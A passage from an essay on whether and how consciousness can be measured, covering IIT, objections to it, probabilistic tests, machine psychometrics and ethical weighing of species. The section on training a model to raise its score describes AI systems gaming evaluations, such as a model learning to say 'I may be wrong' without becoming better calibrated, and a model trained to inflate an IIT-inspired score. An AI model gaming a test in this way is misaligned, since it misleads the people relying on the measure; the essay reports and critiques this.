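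*Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* raises the further difficulty that people who studied temperature were all studying one thing, whereas sharing information across the brain, monitoring oneself and processing perceptions are several real processes that overlap. Researchers might discover this if one group of tests indicated that fish are conscious and another indicated that they aren't. Scientists learned to distinguish heat from temperature in a similar way, when they found that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. They could then study both, but if tests for consciousness split, we would want to know which group detected experience, and we couldn't find out by running more of the same tests.

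Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, rejects the whole project. Love argues that scientific findings don't depend on anyone's point of view, but an experience exists only from the point of view of whoever has it. IIT implies that a suitably connected power grid could have a higher Φ than a human brain. We can't ask the grid whether it is conscious, so Love thinks the theory's supporters have no way to find out if Φ is the wrong quantity. Love adds that even with pain, which patients can report, no biological marker can prove a patient's report wrong.

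This seems right about the power grid, but researchers could discover that Φ doesn't measure consciousness in people. If they could calculate it for a human brain, and it rose whenever an anesthetic took effect, hardly anyone would still think it was the amount of consciousness. Love accepts that research on anesthesia is good science, but compares a science of experience itself to a science of the meaning of life. The comparison is unconvincing because an anesthetist can take away someone's consciousness for an hour and give it back. Love's objection is much stronger for things that can't report experiences and don't closely resemble anything that can.

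### Measures that claim less

Some of these problems disappear if we don't use a measure to show how conscious something is. Negro and Mudrik treat tests for consciousness as evidence that should change how confident we are that something is conscious. If a test leaves us 60 percent confident that a patient is conscious, that number describes our uncertainty and doesn't mean the patient is 0.6 conscious. They think the perturbational complexity index is now credible mainly because it has worked in practice, including in predicting which patients will recover.

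In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose measuring how artificial agents behave without deciding whether they are conscious. This approach is meant to avoid both dismissing a system because it isn't biological and crediting it with an inner life because it speaks fluently. Instead of a single score, each system would get a profile that includes how easily users can talk it into a false belief, whether it tracks where its information came from, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

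We can check whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy without a theory of consciousness. If a system says it is 90 percent sure of each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them should be correct. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin would also measure features that some theories connect with consciousness, such as how well a system monitors itself. If one of those theories is true, these results might be evidence about experience. Even without that evidence, they are useful for deciding how far to trust a system with medical or legal work.

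### Training a model to raise its score

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that developers may train systems to do well on whatever test is popular. A model can learn to say "I may be wrong" without becoming less overconfident. This is an example of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately with a score based on IIT. They reduced the numbers inside a language model at each token to four or five units, each either on or off, and counted how often one state of these units followed another as the model wrote. Their computers couldn't calculate Φ for more than three units, so they used intrinsic information, *p × log₂(p / q)*, which comes from an early step of IIT's calculation.

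Four units have 16 possible states. Suppose the most likely next state has an average probability of 1/16. If the current state always leads to it, the score for its effect is 1 × log₂(16) = 4. If it does so only half the time, the score is ½ × log₂(8) = 1.5. The model can therefore raise its score by writing text in which one state leads more predictably to the next. Akbari and colleagues added this score to a reward for correct answers and trained the model to maximize the total.

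| Test | Before training | Trained for correct answers only | Trained for correct answers and the IIT-inspired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,831 tokens, 89% correct | 2,930 tokens, 90% correct | 2,248 tokens, 89% correct |
| Number puzzles | 1,189 tokens, 30% correct | 2,283 tokens, 37% correct | 1,078 tokens, 35% correct |
| Difficult science questions | 5,753 tokens, 17% correct | 5,172 tokens, 40% correct | 3,988 tokens, 23% correct |

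These results are for the version with four units. Its answers to the science questions were 31 percent shorter than before training and slightly more accurate. They were still much less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers. Shorter answers take less computation to produce, so the method may be useful.

Training raised the score, as a match held under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. The higher score is no reason to think that the model became more conscious. Akbari and colleagues say that having such features doesn't imply that a model is conscious, although they also call the score a measure of "token-level consciousness". According to IIT itself, consciousness depends on the physical machine, and the training didn't change the chips' wiring.

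The perturbational complexity index is less vulnerable to this problem, because nobody trains patients to have complex brain responses. Developers can train an AI system to score highly on almost any published test, and they may do so by accident if the test gives points for something that users like.

### Which use needs which scale

Michel points out that a measure only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. In a 2010 experiment, researchers tested people's awareness of images before and after applying magnetic pulses to the front of their brains, and compared the change with the effect of fake pulses. If the participants were equally overcautious in their reports throughout, their caution wouldn't affect the comparison, though other uses require a more accurate measure.

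| Use | What the measure must provide |
|---|---|
| Following changes in one person or animal | Errors that stay the same throughout |
| Sorting patients | A reliable indicator with known error rates |
| Comparing species | A shared scale, on which a higher score means more of the same thing in both |
| Weighing interests | A ratio scale and a moral premise |

Doctors can sort patients without knowing how conscious each one is, but they have to decide which mistake is worse, because a lower cut-off misses fewer conscious patients but gives more false alarms. They can use an indicator to find out how common each mistake is, but not how bad it is. Bayne and colleagues note that people who think the moral stakes are high may prefer a test that misses as few conscious beings as possible.

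We would need a shared scale to compare the consciousness of a crow with that of an octopus. Thermometers of different types could share a scale because people put them in the same melting ice and the same steam, which served as fixed points. We have nothing like a fixed point for crows and octopuses, because we know of no state that is equally conscious in both.

Weighing interests requires knowing how many times as conscious one being is as another. Suppose that a charity can spare either 10 pigs or 60 hens from equally severe pain. If a being's pain matters in proportion to how conscious the being is, the charity should help the pigs only if a pig is more than six times as conscious as a hen. Scientists obtained such ratios for temperature only once they had a good theory of heat.

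Even with those ratios, the charity would need a reason to think that pain matters more in a more conscious being. Bayne and colleagues describe several views about why consciousness matters morally. One view is that the ability to feel good or bad is what matters, and another is that any experience is enough. Others give more weight to complex experience or to self-consciousness. Someone who thinks that equally severe pain is equally bad in any animal would help the 60 hens, even if an instrument showed that each pig was a hundred times as conscious as a hen.
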